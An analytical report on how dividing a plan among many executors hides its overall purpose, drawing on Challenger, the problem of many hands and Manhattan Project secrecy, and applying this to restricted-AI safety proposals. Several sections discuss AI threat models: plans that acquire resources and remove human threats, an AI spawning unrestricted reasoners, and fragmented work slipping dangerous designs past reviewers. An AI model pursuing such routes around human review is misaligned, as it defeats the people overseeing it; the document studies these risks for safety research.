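# Divided execution and the loss of sight of the whole plan

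## What a person carrying out one part of a plan can judge

Governments and firms usually divide a large plan, such as building an airliner or a dam, into parts. They hand most of the parts to contractors and suppliers and apply to several agencies for permission. As a result, a welder, a parts supplier or a permit officer can do careful work for years without ever seeing the plan's purpose or total effect.

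Divided execution matters for some proposals to make advanced AI safe. These would confine a system, called a *restricted AI*, to a domain such as physics or engineering, keep it from modelling people or itself, and have it produce designs for people to build. Part of the appeal is that the builders would presumably notice a dangerous design and stop. It is unclear whether they would still provide this check if each of them saw only one part. Most of the evidence comes from plans that humans drew up.

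In this report, the *whole plan* is the full set of steps, their order and their intended joint result. An *executor* is a person or firm that carries out one part of the plan. The *integrator*, if there is one, is the person or body responsible for making the parts work as one system. *Part-level review* checks one step, component or permit on its own, as when an inspector certifies the wiring of a single flat. *Plan-level review* checks what all the parts will do together, such as whether the whole block of flats will overload the substation.

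### Hidden plans and scattered plans

People can lose sight of a whole plan because someone hides it from them. *Compartmentalization* means deliberately limiting each person's knowledge to what their task requires. Armies and intelligence services do this under the rule of "need to know", reasoning that a secret is less likely to leak if fewer people know it. Thousands of people helped to plan the Normandy landings of 1944, but only a small number knew their full scope. The American atomic bomb project worked on the same principle. An executor working under this rule still knows that the plan has parts they haven't been told about. A *cover story* hides this too, by giving the executor's part a false purpose that makes it look ordinary.

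People can also lose sight of the whole plan when nobody is hiding anything. This is *incidental fragmentation*, the ordinary result of dividing labour. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named its organisational side *structural secrecy* in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Her paper *Rational choice situated action and the social control of organizations* defines the term as the ways an organisation's structure and its relations with regulators impede knowledge of what goes on inside. Rank, distance and specialist language keep people from understanding each other's work, and rules that make everyone circulate more paper can leave them reading less of it. NASA held a review before each launch to counter this, with outsiders whose job was to attack each team's analysis. But Vaughan recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004)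 that thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest tier had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the top tier.

Concealment and fragmentation are harder to tell apart afterwards than their definitions suggest. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that NASA managers had suppressed information and broken rules. Vaughan examined the agency's records and concluded that the managers had followed the rules, and that everyone involved already knew about the recurring damage to the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Over years of flights, engineers and managers together had come to class the damage as an acceptable risk. If she is right, replacing the managers would have left their successors in much the same position. Forcing disclosure helps against concealment but may do little against fragmentation, because someone still has to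 put the pieces together.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. On the standard view, which Thompson restates in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Dividing the work makes both excuses easier to claim, but Thompson limits their use. He argues that ignorance does not excuse people who arranged not to know or neglected to find out, and that "someone else would have done it" would excuse everyone who carried out the plan if it excused any one of them. Still, he concedes that the harm can exceed the sum of what the individuals can fairly be blamed for.

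### Three conditions for a check

Thompson's two excuses imply that a person carrying out one part of a plan can act as a check on the whole only if they have *knowledge* of it and the *power* to stop it or report it to somebody who can. Between learning of the plan and acting on it, they also need the *competence* to judge it.

A person can know enough to worry about a plan without knowing the whole plan. A chemist who learns where drums of a chemical are going next may know enough, while a colleague who knows every property of the chemical but not its destination does not.

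Competence is a separate matter, since a bricklayer with the full plans of a dam still cannot tell whether its foundations will hold. It could become the scarcest of the three when the design comes from an AI, because the more the design surpasses what human engineers would have produced, the fewer of them can assess it. The *Challenger* case is a reason not to overstate this. After the accident, two of the commission's investigators, neither an engineer, compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found that damage was associated with cold. They had the advantage of knowing what to look for, but the data had been available the night before the launch, when engineers were arguing about cold and believed they lacked the numbers to make their case.

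The *Challenger* records also show how one engineer saw his lack of power. He told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but "really I'm not of that grade structure or anything". Power may also affect knowledge. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants with a meaningful choice. This finding about what people felt does not establish that they knew less, but it suggests that an executor whose signature changes nothing may stop thinking of the outcome as his or her business.

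*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list for the supervision of AI. It holds that an overseer is effective if and only if he or she has causal power, "epistemic access" (sufficient understanding of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers much of what knowledge and competence cover here. Fitting intentions are a useful addition, because knowledge, competence and power make a check possible but do not ensure that it happens. A contractor who is paid on delivery, for example, may have all the means to check a plan and no wish to do so.

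Knowledge and independence can conflict. Thompson wants overseers to have both, but observes that inside knowledge tends to come through years of friendship with insiders. Likewise, the person carrying out part of a plan who sees the most of it will often have the most to lose by halting it.

### Effects that arise only from the parts together

The *aggregate effect* of a plan is the joint result of its many actions, and it comes about in two ways.

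The effects of separate actions may add up to harm even when each is harmless alone. Suppose that a river tolerates 100 units of a pollutant a day and that ten plants apply for permits, each to release 12. An officer who judges each application separately compares 12 with 100 and approves it. After ten approvals the river receives 120 units a day, even though no applicant lied and the officers made no miscalculation. The ninth permit takes the total past the limit, to 108, although the ninth plant pollutes no more than the first. Ecologists and environmental lawyers call this pattern the "tyranny of small decisions".

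Additive effects are fairly easy to handle. Someone who knows that ten plants are coming can cap each at 10 units, and the officers can then go back to looking at one application at a time. But to set the cap, someone has to review the whole plan once and know how many plants there will be.

Effects may also interact, making parts that are safe alone unsafe together. One contractor might fit a pipe with a valve that closes when the power fails, to prevent a spill. Another might fit a pump that switches to a battery when the power fails, to keep the coolant moving. Both precautions are sensible, and both devices pass their tests. In a blackout, the pump drives coolant against the closed valve until the pipe bursts. Someone who assessed each part alone and added up the harms would miss this danger, because neither part does any harm by itself.

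Limiting each part separately will not solve that problem. Engineers could test the parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and 500 parts make 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. Engineers therefore specify in advance what each part may do to its neighbours, and have an integrator enforce the specification. How well this works depends largely on how well they foresaw the ways one part can affect another.

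Reviewers who each see only one part of a harmful plan can therefore approve every part, even if each of them judges that part correctly. A planner who wanted to get a harmful plan past them could deliberately divide it so that each part would pass.

### The chance that somebody raises an alarm

One might hope that numbers make up for this. A large plan has many executors, and it takes only one to speak up. If each of *N* executors independently has a chance *p* of raising an alarm, each stays silent with chance 1 − *p*, all of them stay silent with chance (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one alarm is

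1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With 500 executors, the chance that at least one reports the danger is about 99% if *p* = 0.01, but about 5% if *p* = 0.0001. The hope therefore depends heavily on *p*, and the three conditions give some idea of how small *p* can get. If one executor in ten learns enough about the whole, one in ten of those can recognise the danger, and one in a hundred of those dares to report it, *p* is 0.0001. If everyone who recognised the danger reported it, *p* would be 0.01. These fractions are invented, but they show that protecting people who report can matter as much as hiring a hundred times as many executors.

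Real figures are scarce, and the closest ones concern leaks. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same expression for the yearly rate at which insiders expose a conspiracy. He estimated *p* from three scandals: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates range from about 4 in a million to about 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year, which gives a group of 500 people a 0.2% to 12% chance of exposure each year. These estimates are rough because he counted whole workforces as insiders, which pushes *p* down, and used only conspiracies that came to light, which may push it up.

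In his account, only people with adequate knowledge of the deception count towards *N*. A compartmentalized project with 10,000 executors and 100 informed people therefore has an *N* of 100, and the other 9,900 can help expose it only if they can work out what they are building. He also describes how an alarm may achieve nothing. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997 about the laboratory's methods, and they ignored him.

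A high *p* is useful only if executors on harmless projects raise alarms less often. If they also raised alarms at a rate of one in a hundred, about 99% of harmless projects with 500 executors would produce at least one, and whoever received the alarms would learn nothing from them.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the executors act independently, so that one executor's silence has no bearing on whether the others speak. A shared cover story makes them likely to stay silent together. Suppose the story convinces everybody nine times in ten, and nobody speaks. The tenth time it fails, and each executor then has a one in ten chance of raising an alarm. Any single executor's chance is still 0.01 overall, but the chance that at least one of the 500 speaks is now about 10% instead of 99%. With 5,000 executors it would still be about 10%, because adding people doesn't help when the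 same story deceives them all.

In the classical theory of juries, a majority of fairly competent and independent jurors becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that when jurors all see the same body of evidence, the chance of a correct verdict approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Evidence can mislead even when nobody lies. At NASA nobody told the reviewers a cover story, but they all relied on the booster team's own analysis and, as Vaughan found, could challenge only what the team presented. As a result, the several tiers of reviewers gave a good deal less protection than their number suggests.

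## Restricted AI that plans while people build

Proposals for restricted AI differ in what the people around the system would have to do. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one of the simplest, "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods of inspecting a model's internal workings) to make sure that it wasn't thinking about anything outside this "sandbox".

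The main attraction is that a model with no picture of human behaviour should be much worse at tricking people. Hubinger cites *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, for a fuller account of why avoiding such a picture could be valuable. He also suspects that a model which represents agents, such as people, is more likely to become an agent itself, pursuing goals of its own. A STEM AI could still be very useful, since solving problems in protein folding or nanotechnology might help to cure major illnesses.

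Hubinger also sees serious limits. He expects even the best possible STEM AIs to have aims that put them at odds with humans, because resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. A model that considers only its sandbox could also create other models that consider things outside the sandbox. Because a STEM AI cannot think about people, it cannot help with *alignment*, the work of making AI systems do what people want. The technology it produces might therefore make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer.

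He does not discuss who would build what a STEM AI designs. His safety claim is about the model and does not address whether human builders would catch a bad design.

Oxford researcher Eric Drexler's "open agency model" deals more directly with the step from plan to action. In an open agency, various AI models propose plans, other systems criticise and compare them, and various agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and budget. Independent monitoring then guides revisions. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that both plans and acts, and may not disclose its plans. He has in mind using open agencies for tasks like building a factory or developing a drug, where people already separate planning from management, execution and auditing.

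Drexler's open agency model does not require planners to be ignorant of people, since the planners could be language models, which learn how people behave from their training data. It does not require humans to carry out the plans either, because AI systems of any ability could fill the roles it describes. Anyone who hopes that people will check a restricted AI's plans is drawing on both STEM AI, which limits what the planner knows, and the open agency model, which puts the plan where others can read it.

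Yoshua Bengio and colleagues went further in avoiding agents when they proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. It would explain observations and answer questions, with probabilities attached, instead of acting in the world. They suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would do harm. Reviewers could presumably ask it similar questions about all the parts of a plan together. Answering questions is hard to separate from planning, though. Hubinger says of a related proposal that a model which can say what the best action would be is probably already running some kind of optimisation, in effect a search through possible actions.

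### What human builders might add

If people have to build what an AI system designs, they can at least read the design first, whereas a system that acts by itself may give them no chance to object until it has acted. Drexler argues that plans in an open agency have to be intelligible to whoever carries them out and so, "with caveats", may be intelligible to humans as well. He adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. In his model, the agency also loses little by rejecting a plan, since its planners produce many proposals and it discards most of them anyway. By contrast, a human board that rejects its only plan may lose months.

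Building also takes time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI changes the world only as fast as people and institutions adapt to it. A factory needs land, permits, equipment and inspections, and each gives someone a chance to ask questions. Reviewers can also change a plan, for example by insisting on a small pilot plant before a large one. Drexler thinks small steps and separate roles would make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic.

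These advantages are real, but they don't all belong to the same people. Drexler's critics do plan-level review, reading a plan while it is still whole. A contractor gets a piece of it after someone else has divided it. If a company simply put a restricted AI's design out to tender, hundreds of people might read parts of it, and perhaps nobody would read all of it. Slow institutions would not change this by themselves, because a project can take ten years without anyone spending even a week studying what the parts will do together.

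### Danger in the plan itself

Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, argues that the danger is in plans rather than in agents. He imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal such as "whole-brain emulation" (running a human brain as software). He believes that pressing a button to execute the plan would very probably kill everyone.

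He reasons that a plan for something so difficult has to build up knowledge and capabilities that would also be enough to do many other dangerous things. The plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats. Both kinds of step endanger people, even if nobody wishes them harm, because people consume food, water and air that the plan could use, and they could build a rival system. If he is right, conscientious human builders who followed such a plan would get the same result as a malicious machine.

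Bensinger concedes in a footnote that random plans are not a particularly good model of what machine learning produces, but he claims they are a better model than the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses. He thinks people trust plans because the ones they have seen so far were either weak or made by other humans, who share most of their values.

The button also matters because pressing it bypasses everyone who would otherwise order the materials, apply for the permits and wonder what they were for. Human science has carried out many ambitious plans without killing everybody, and reviews and checks are presumably part of the reason. Bensinger's conclusion extends to plans that people carry out only if those people would fail to recognise the dangerous steps or be unable to refuse them, and his thought experiment gives no reason to believe this.

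Most crews would refuse an instruction that plainly endangered a town, but gathering resources looks like ordinary procurement, since every large project buys land, electricity and chemicals. Each purchase may be reasonable for the contract it serves, and only someone who adds up the purchases would see that the project is acquiring far more than its stated purpose requires. Reviewing each part separately is therefore badly suited to catching some of the steps that worry Bensinger most.

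Whole-brain emulation is an awkward example for supporters of STEM AI. Hubinger suggests using a STEM AI to work on this technology because the technology might help with alignment, though he is unsure that it would.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022), a post on an online forum, describes two problems with the obvious remedy of inspecting the plans and throwing out the bad ones. People may not be able to tell which plans are harmful, and they may have to read a great many before they reach a good one. The post presents a lightly fictionalised conversation between Raemon and John Wentworth, who works on alignment, about asking an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth thinks that most conceivable plans fail, and that most of those that work do so by acquiring power in ways that are bad for humans. He suspects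 that people instead picture an oracle producing 100 plans, half of them reasonable.

In the discussion that followed, one participant doubted that the rarity of good plans mattered much, because anyone who can tell good plans from bad can train a system to look for good ones. Picking out one plan in 100 takes about 7 bits of information and picking out one in 10 billion takes about 33, which did not seem to this participant a difference in kind. Another participant asked how this would work if judging a single plan took ten hours of thought. At that rate, reviewing plans until a one-in-10-billion plan turned up would take about 11 million years. The first participant answered that reviewers could instead say which of two bad plans was better, or which part of a plan was at fault, and a model could learn to predict their judgements.

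That answer is reasonable for plans that contain a bad part. It helps less when the danger comes from an interaction, as with the valve and the pump, which are each safe until a blackout. A reviewer asked to mark the faulty part would find none. Comparing whole plans could still work, but only if reviewers can foresee what the parts will do together, which is in doubt.

### Plans too large to write down

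Inspection also requires a written plan. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a comment on Raemon's post that hard tasks may have no complete plan to inspect.

A biologist usually decides on the next experiment after seeing the results of the last one. To write the whole programme in advance, a planner would need a branch for every result that might occur. Even if each experiment had only two possible results, 40 experiments in a row would give 2^40 branches, or about a trillion. A surprising result can also force scientists to rethink their basic concepts, and a planner preparing for every surprise would have to do this rethinking for countless results that never occur.

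A "reasoner", meaning anything that can take in new results and decide what to do next, avoids all this. The instruction to run the experiment, digest the result and choose the next one is short and covers every branch. Soares calls reasoners "a way of compressing plans". He concludes that an oracle faced with such a task can return only one of the following:

- no plan
- a report that it has run out of memory or time
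- a plan that involves running a reasoner in real time
- a request for observations as they come in, answered each time with a single local action that is inscrutable by default.

An oracle that finds no plan or runs out of resources is harmless, but Soares considers it about as useful as a rock.

A plan could run to thousands of clear pages and look complete, yet include an instruction to switch on a reasoner and follow its recommendations. Reviewers could understand that instruction perfectly without knowing what would happen next. They would have to judge the reasoner, and Soares doubts that the oracle would make this easy by describing a mind with a clean design and obvious goals. If such minds were easy to specify, people would already be building them. The reasoner also might not share the oracle's restrictions. Hubinger has the same worry about a STEM AI that creates other models,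 though here people would build the reasoner.

The reasoner could also be a person. Construction plans often work this way, for example by requiring the crew to stop and call the engineer if they strike soft ground. If human experts made the decision at every such point, they would keep a good deal of control, and this may be the best argument for leaving execution to people. But it works only if people can do the reasoning, and they may not be able to for the problems on which they most want an AI's help.

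If the oracle instead gives one instruction at a time, reviewers have no whole plan to read, because the later steps depend on measurements that nobody has made yet. For example, it might ask a laboratory to cast an alloy and report its hardness, then respond to the result by asking for another alloy with a little more nickel, and so on for a thousand rounds. Until those requests are made, the plan exists only as the system's tendency to respond to results in one way rather than another. The laboratory can refuse any request, but its staff would have a complete record of the steps only at the end, when it was too late to refuse them.

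A person can lose sight of the whole plan even when she does all the work. An engineer who carried out every one of the AI's instructions herself would know the steps taken so far but not the ones to come.

Reviewers could improve somewhat on this default by demanding a reason for each instruction and a forecast of the next dozen, and refusing to proceed without them. Something similar happens in Drexler's open agency, which acts in small steps and revises its plan as results arrive. Reviewers would then have a written plan, but it would be provisional and extend only as far ahead as the system could forecast. After enough revisions, they might have approved something they would have rejected at the start.

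Fixed rules about which steps are acceptable would probably not fill the gap. Forum user dxu observes in *dxu's shortform* that as tasks get longer, the possible routes to a result multiply until specifying the result is easier than putting useful limits on the steps. A player can play noughts and crosses perfectly by following a few rules about moves, without looking ahead, but in more complex settings such rules generally lose to a search for whatever achieves the goal. If a reviewer had a list of forbidden steps, the planner would still have very many other routes to the same outcome.

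People disagree about how often oracles would run into Soares's problem, and much of the debate was about chess. Soares had said that no oracle could announce at the start of a game which moves to play, because the opponent has too many possible replies. One participant suggested that an oracle might still write instructions for beating one particular expert once, by exploiting regularities in that expert's play. Others discussed whether a beginner could beat the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen by memorising a book of lines in which his replies were almost forced.

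A participant tested this idea on recorded games, following an opening with highly predictable replies. Six replies in a row had frequencies of 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85%, so a game had about a 20% chance of staying on the line for all six. If the replies stayed equally predictable for 30 moves, the participant's estimate of a typical game's length, the line would hold in about one game in 2,800. The person who had defended forced lines gave up on them.

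Construction differs from chess, however, because no opponent is choosing replies in order to win. Engineers write complete plans for bridges, with instructions for the more common surprises, and the plans mostly work. Soares's argument therefore applies more strongly to research than to construction. A restricted AI might well give people a whole plan to read if they asked for a bridge, but it might give them one instruction at a time if they asked for a new class of drug.

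The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the argument proves too much. Its reasoning has the same structure if "cure cancer" in Raemon's dialogue is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet people have built chess programs that beat grandmasters and do no harm. Something must distinguish the dangerous tasks, and Ngo did not think anyone had shown whether curing cancer is one of them. He pointed out that evolution shaped humans strongly for pursuing goals and poorly for abstract thought, so an AI might surpass them at science while being much less goal-directed.

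Some participants replied that chess and mathematics are safe because people can easily check the output. A program that can only output chess moves can do little else, and a proof is either valid or not. This is a good reply. In a fully formal proof, the conclusion holds if every step follows from the ones before it, so reviewing the parts amounts to reviewing the whole plan. Engineering lacks this guarantee, because a factory can explode even when every component meets its specification.

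Soares allowed from the beginning that enormous amounts of fast trial and error might cure cancer without a reasoner. Later in the thread he agreed that he had oversimplified, and that a plan can be compressed to some degree without a full reasoner. But he still held that saying "but my AI only generates plans" does not settle whether the AI is safe. One still has to ask how the plan became short enough to write down, and what kind of thinking it requires once people start to carry it out.

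### Cover stories and ordinary division

Suppose a restricted AI writes out a complete, dangerous plan, and people start to build it. There is a fairly good argument that the AI could not deceive them. To invent a cover story they would believe, it would need information about what they already know, what they would find ordinary and what would make them suspicious, and a system with no model of people lacks this information.

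The argument depends on the restriction holding. Bensinger wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to inspect an AI that was developing nanotechnology and verify that it was unable to think about humans. Plans may also mislead people even if the system has no model of people and is not trying to deceive them. If people discard the plans that alarm them and keep the rest, or train the system on what they keep, the surviving plans will tend to be those whose dangers people overlook. Raemon's dialogue touches on this possibility through the question of whether training an oracle to give only reasonable-seeming plans would make matters better or worse.

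Even if the AI could not deceive anybody, the builders might never see the danger. A company that received the design would divide it into contracts, as it would with a design from its own engineers. The pump supplier would get a flow rate and a pressure, and would probably not ask what the pump was for. One agency would review the emissions and another the wiring. The AI would not have to arrange this or even know that companies and agencies exist. An AI that could hire people might divide the work on purpose, but ordinary procurement would divide it anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a hypothetical executor who carries out an AI's instructions without knowing what they are for.

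The restriction therefore addresses concealment but not incidental fragmentation. It does not address all concealment, since the AI's owners may compartmentalize the project themselves to protect a trade secret or a military advantage.

Dividing a plan among many people can prevent alarms as effectively as lying to them. In the invented example of 500 executors, the chance that at least one would raise an alarm was about 10% when they were all given the same cover story, and about 5% when they judged independently but each was very unlikely to recognise the danger and report it.

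An AI without models of people might make the fragmentation worse. To explain a design well, an author has to anticipate what readers will misunderstand. A restricted AI could specify the tolerance of a seal, but it would have trouble foreseeing that a contractor will fit a cheaper one, or that two suppliers will each assume the other has tested the joint. It would not know which of its thousands of specifications needed a warning. The restriction that keeps it from misleading the builders may therefore also keep it from informing them, and Drexler's rule of rejecting poorly explained plans might exclude much of what it produced.

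People would have to supply the missing explanations, which they could do only if some of them understood the whole design. Another proposal in Hubinger's overview, "microscope AI", is meant to give people this kind of understanding. They would use transparency tools to study what a model had learned, then make the decisions themselves. Hubinger thinks this could be practical when people have only a few important decisions to make. A large construction project has some decisions like that, such as whether to go ahead at all, but it also has thousands of small ones, and the people making those would mostly be working from a contract.

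## The Manhattan Project

Almost nobody who worked on the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War could see the whole plan. The US Army ran the project through its Manhattan Engineer District, with General Leslie Groves in overall command. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, from the much more common uranium-238. Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Much of the early research was done at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory. The project had cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Department of Energy's official history.

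The project's planners were human and knew whom they had to hide the plan from, which a restricted AI might not know. But someone occasionally told the builders what they were building, so the project also offers some evidence of what difference that knowledge makes.

### Groves's system

Groves compartmentalized the whole project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes how badges marked what each person could know. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required. Leading scientists wore white ones and generally knew that the goal was a bomb. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

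The contracts divided the work further. For one of the Oak Ridge plants, Stone & Webster handled design and construction, Tennessee Eastman supplied the operators, and Westinghouse, Allis-Chalmers, Chapman Valve and General Electric made the equipment. The Army also worried that outsiders might work out the plan from its purchases, so Los Alamos ordered many of its supplies through an office in Los Angeles. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) explains that the nature and volume of the orders could have revealed what the laboratory was doing and how far it had got. When its staff needed information about guns or explosives from other agencies, they used blind addresses and a Denver telephone number.

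Some of the people left out were nominally in charge. The University of California held the contract to run Los Alamos, but security rules kept its officers out of discussions of technical and administrative policy. Most of the Army officers who administered the town around the laboratory did not know what the laboratory did.

Groves was the integrator, and the museum calls him the only person who knew about the entire project. Even he depended on what others chose to tell him. In November 1942 he and the project's scientific committee found out that Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, was building the first experimental reactor under the stands of a sports field in the middle of the city without having consulted either of them. Groves and a group of scientists took several days to conclude that the experiment posed little danger to Chicago.

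### How many people knew

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944, according to a once-secret Army personnel report used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Many more people passed through because turnover was high. The report's graph of hires shows about 610,000 by the end of 1946. To estimate how many of these came before the bombings of August 1945, Wellerstein assumed that the project replaced about 17% of its workforce every month, which roughly matches both the average at the two largest sites and the total number of hires. This gave about 485,000 people, or one American in 250. The figure is approximate because turnover varied a good deal from month to month and anyone hired twice is counted twice.

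The number who knew the purpose is much less certain. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, reports his guess that maybe 1% of employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon, but gives no calculation behind it. One percent would be about 1,250 people at the peak, or about 4,850 of everyone hired by August 1945. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand employees at most, not all of them scientists, and senior people elsewhere knew too, so a total in the low thousands seems plausible.

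Not all of those few thousand knew the whole plan either. The government published a technical history of the project days after Hiroshima, and physicists who had worked on the bomb learned from it about work outside their own specialities.

Keeping the number of informed people so low made exposure far less likely. At the yearly rates Grimes estimated from other scandals, the chance of exposure each year would have been between 40% and near certainty if 125,000 people had known the secret, and between 0.5% and 27% if 1,250 had. These ranges are rough, and probably too low for people who really know a secret.

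Despite the rule, people learned some things through rumour and inference. The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that his colleagues at Princeton didn't buy their train tickets to New Mexico at the local station, to avoid attracting attention. He bought his there, and the clerk immediately connected him with the crates the group had been shipping to Albuquerque for weeks. In early 1944 the columnist John Raper published a story in *The Cleveland Press* that, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, gave the name and location of Los Alamos and identified its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer.

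The fences and guards made it obvious that something big was going on, but it was much harder to guess what it was. LIFE reported that laboratory staff, clerks and scientists at Oak Ridge probed each other for information "without result", under threat of ten years in prison or a $10,000 fine. Some of their guesses were sensible but wrong. When they saw new ramps in several of the plants in the spring of 1945, many concluded that President Roosevelt was about to visit in his wheelchair. The ramps were actually for the elderly Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, who toured the plants by car.

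### Workers and contractors

The operators at Oak Ridge knew the least about the plan. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Kenneth Nichols, the officer who ran the District under Groves, said the Army taught Tennessee Eastman's trainees a cover story in their formal lessons. In one version, the plant made a petrol catalyst that would extend the range of bombers. The Army classified this story too, so trainees who kept it to themselves believed they were guarding the real secret.

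Nichols remembered the operators at Oak Ridge as mostly young women who averaged less than eight years of schooling. They watched a needle and, when it moved too far, turned a knob. They couldn't have judged the plan even if they had seen it, and they could stop only their own work. According to Nichols, anyone at Oak Ridge was free to leave.

People left constantly. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at 20% a month, and three workers resigned for every one dismissed. The recorded reasons for resigning were:

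- illness (26%)
- moving elsewhere (19%)
- another job (14%)
- working conditions (13%)
- illness in the family (13%)
- living conditions (7%)
- military service (6%)
- wages (2%).

These reasons account for every resignation, and none concerns the purpose of the work. If a carpenter had somehow guessed the purpose and quit over it, his departure would have looked like any other, and the recruiters, who had priority in hiring skilled labour across the country, would have replaced him.

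Senior managers at the large contractors were much better placed to judge the plan. When Groves asked DuPont to build and run a plutonium plant in late 1942, he told the company about the bomb. Its managers resisted, and told him in an independent appraisal that nobody yet knew whether the chain reaction would work and that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. They understood factories, had reviewed the plan as a whole, and could have refused the job, but they accepted it.

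DuPont did use its power later, on a different matter, to protect itself. Investigators had pursued the company as a munitions maker after the First World War, and it wanted written proof that the Army officers signing its contracts had the authority to do so. Nichols looked into it and found that the officers had been operating for almost two years without establishing what authority they had. The War Department issued the delegation in April 1944 and backdated it to September 1942.

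### Budget officials, Congress and Truman

The officials who provided the money could in principle have stopped the project. General Richards, the War Department's budget officer, knew what the project was for. He and his colleagues placed its funds inside much larger appropriations, under headings such as "Expediting Production". Nichols recalled that Stimson had personally informed three members of the House and three of the Senate. According to Shapin, Groves's count as the bomb neared completion was seven members of Congress. The others voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

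The project's leaders kept it secret from Congress partly to guard against loose talk and partly, according to Shapin, because they feared that elected officials might decide it was a waste of money and cut it off. Gosling calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". As long as the White House supported him, he would have money. This helped the project, but it also meant that the people whose job was to weigh the bomb against other uses of $2 billion never did so.

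The way the District requested money made the total even harder to see. Nichols said that it always had enough to cover its existing commitments and the cost of closing down, but at the beginning never requested the full cost of finishing. The President received estimates of the total, while Congress received requests for one instalment at a time. Roosevelt also approved the project gradually. According to Gosling, no single decision created it, and by the time Roosevelt authorised the full-scale plants in December 1942, earlier and smaller commitments had made that decision inevitable.

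In the spring of 1945, some members of Congress began to question the spending. As a compromise, the subcommittee on military appropriations went to Oak Ridge and held a secret hearing. By then Nichols was asking for another $600 million or $800 million (he couldn't remember which) to complete a project that was nearly finished. Refusing would have wasted most of what the country had already spent. Nichols thought that nobody could hide a project of this size in peacetime, or should be allowed to.

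As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee investigating the war effort and began looking into the project until, according to Nichols, Roosevelt asked him to stop. Roosevelt did not tell him about the bomb even after Truman became vice president. Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died in April 1945 and he became president, the one person who could order or forbid its use. The secret had already reached the Soviet Union. When Truman told Stalin that July that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin seemed oddly unimpressed, probably, as Shapin notes, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been passing information to the Soviets.

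### The uranium solutions at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalization also hid dangers from the people exposed to them. The best-known example is in Feynman's memoir, though it is one participant's recollection, told long after the war and partly to entertain.

When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. This chain reaction sustains itself if enough uranium is packed closely together, but in a small quantity most of the neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily than fast ones, so uranium dissolved in water can become dangerous in a much smaller quantity than a lump of the metal.

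Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to see for himself. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. As Segrè walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate dissolved in water, and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium in the same way. When they said they would, he asked whether it would explode.

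The Army's officers took this as proof that Segrè should never have gone, because now everyone was upset. They knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms in Feynman's telling, and had thought the plant safe because it would never hold that much in purified form. But they did not know that water makes a much smaller amount dangerous. Feynman said a hundredth as much in solution was enough to start a reaction that would kill people nearby with radiation.

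Oppenheimer had one group at Los Alamos calculate safe limits for solutions and another, led by Feynman, do the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman then took the results to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but had missed many more on the other side of the wall. Because neutrons go through walls, two rooms that an inspector had approved separately might still have been lethal together.

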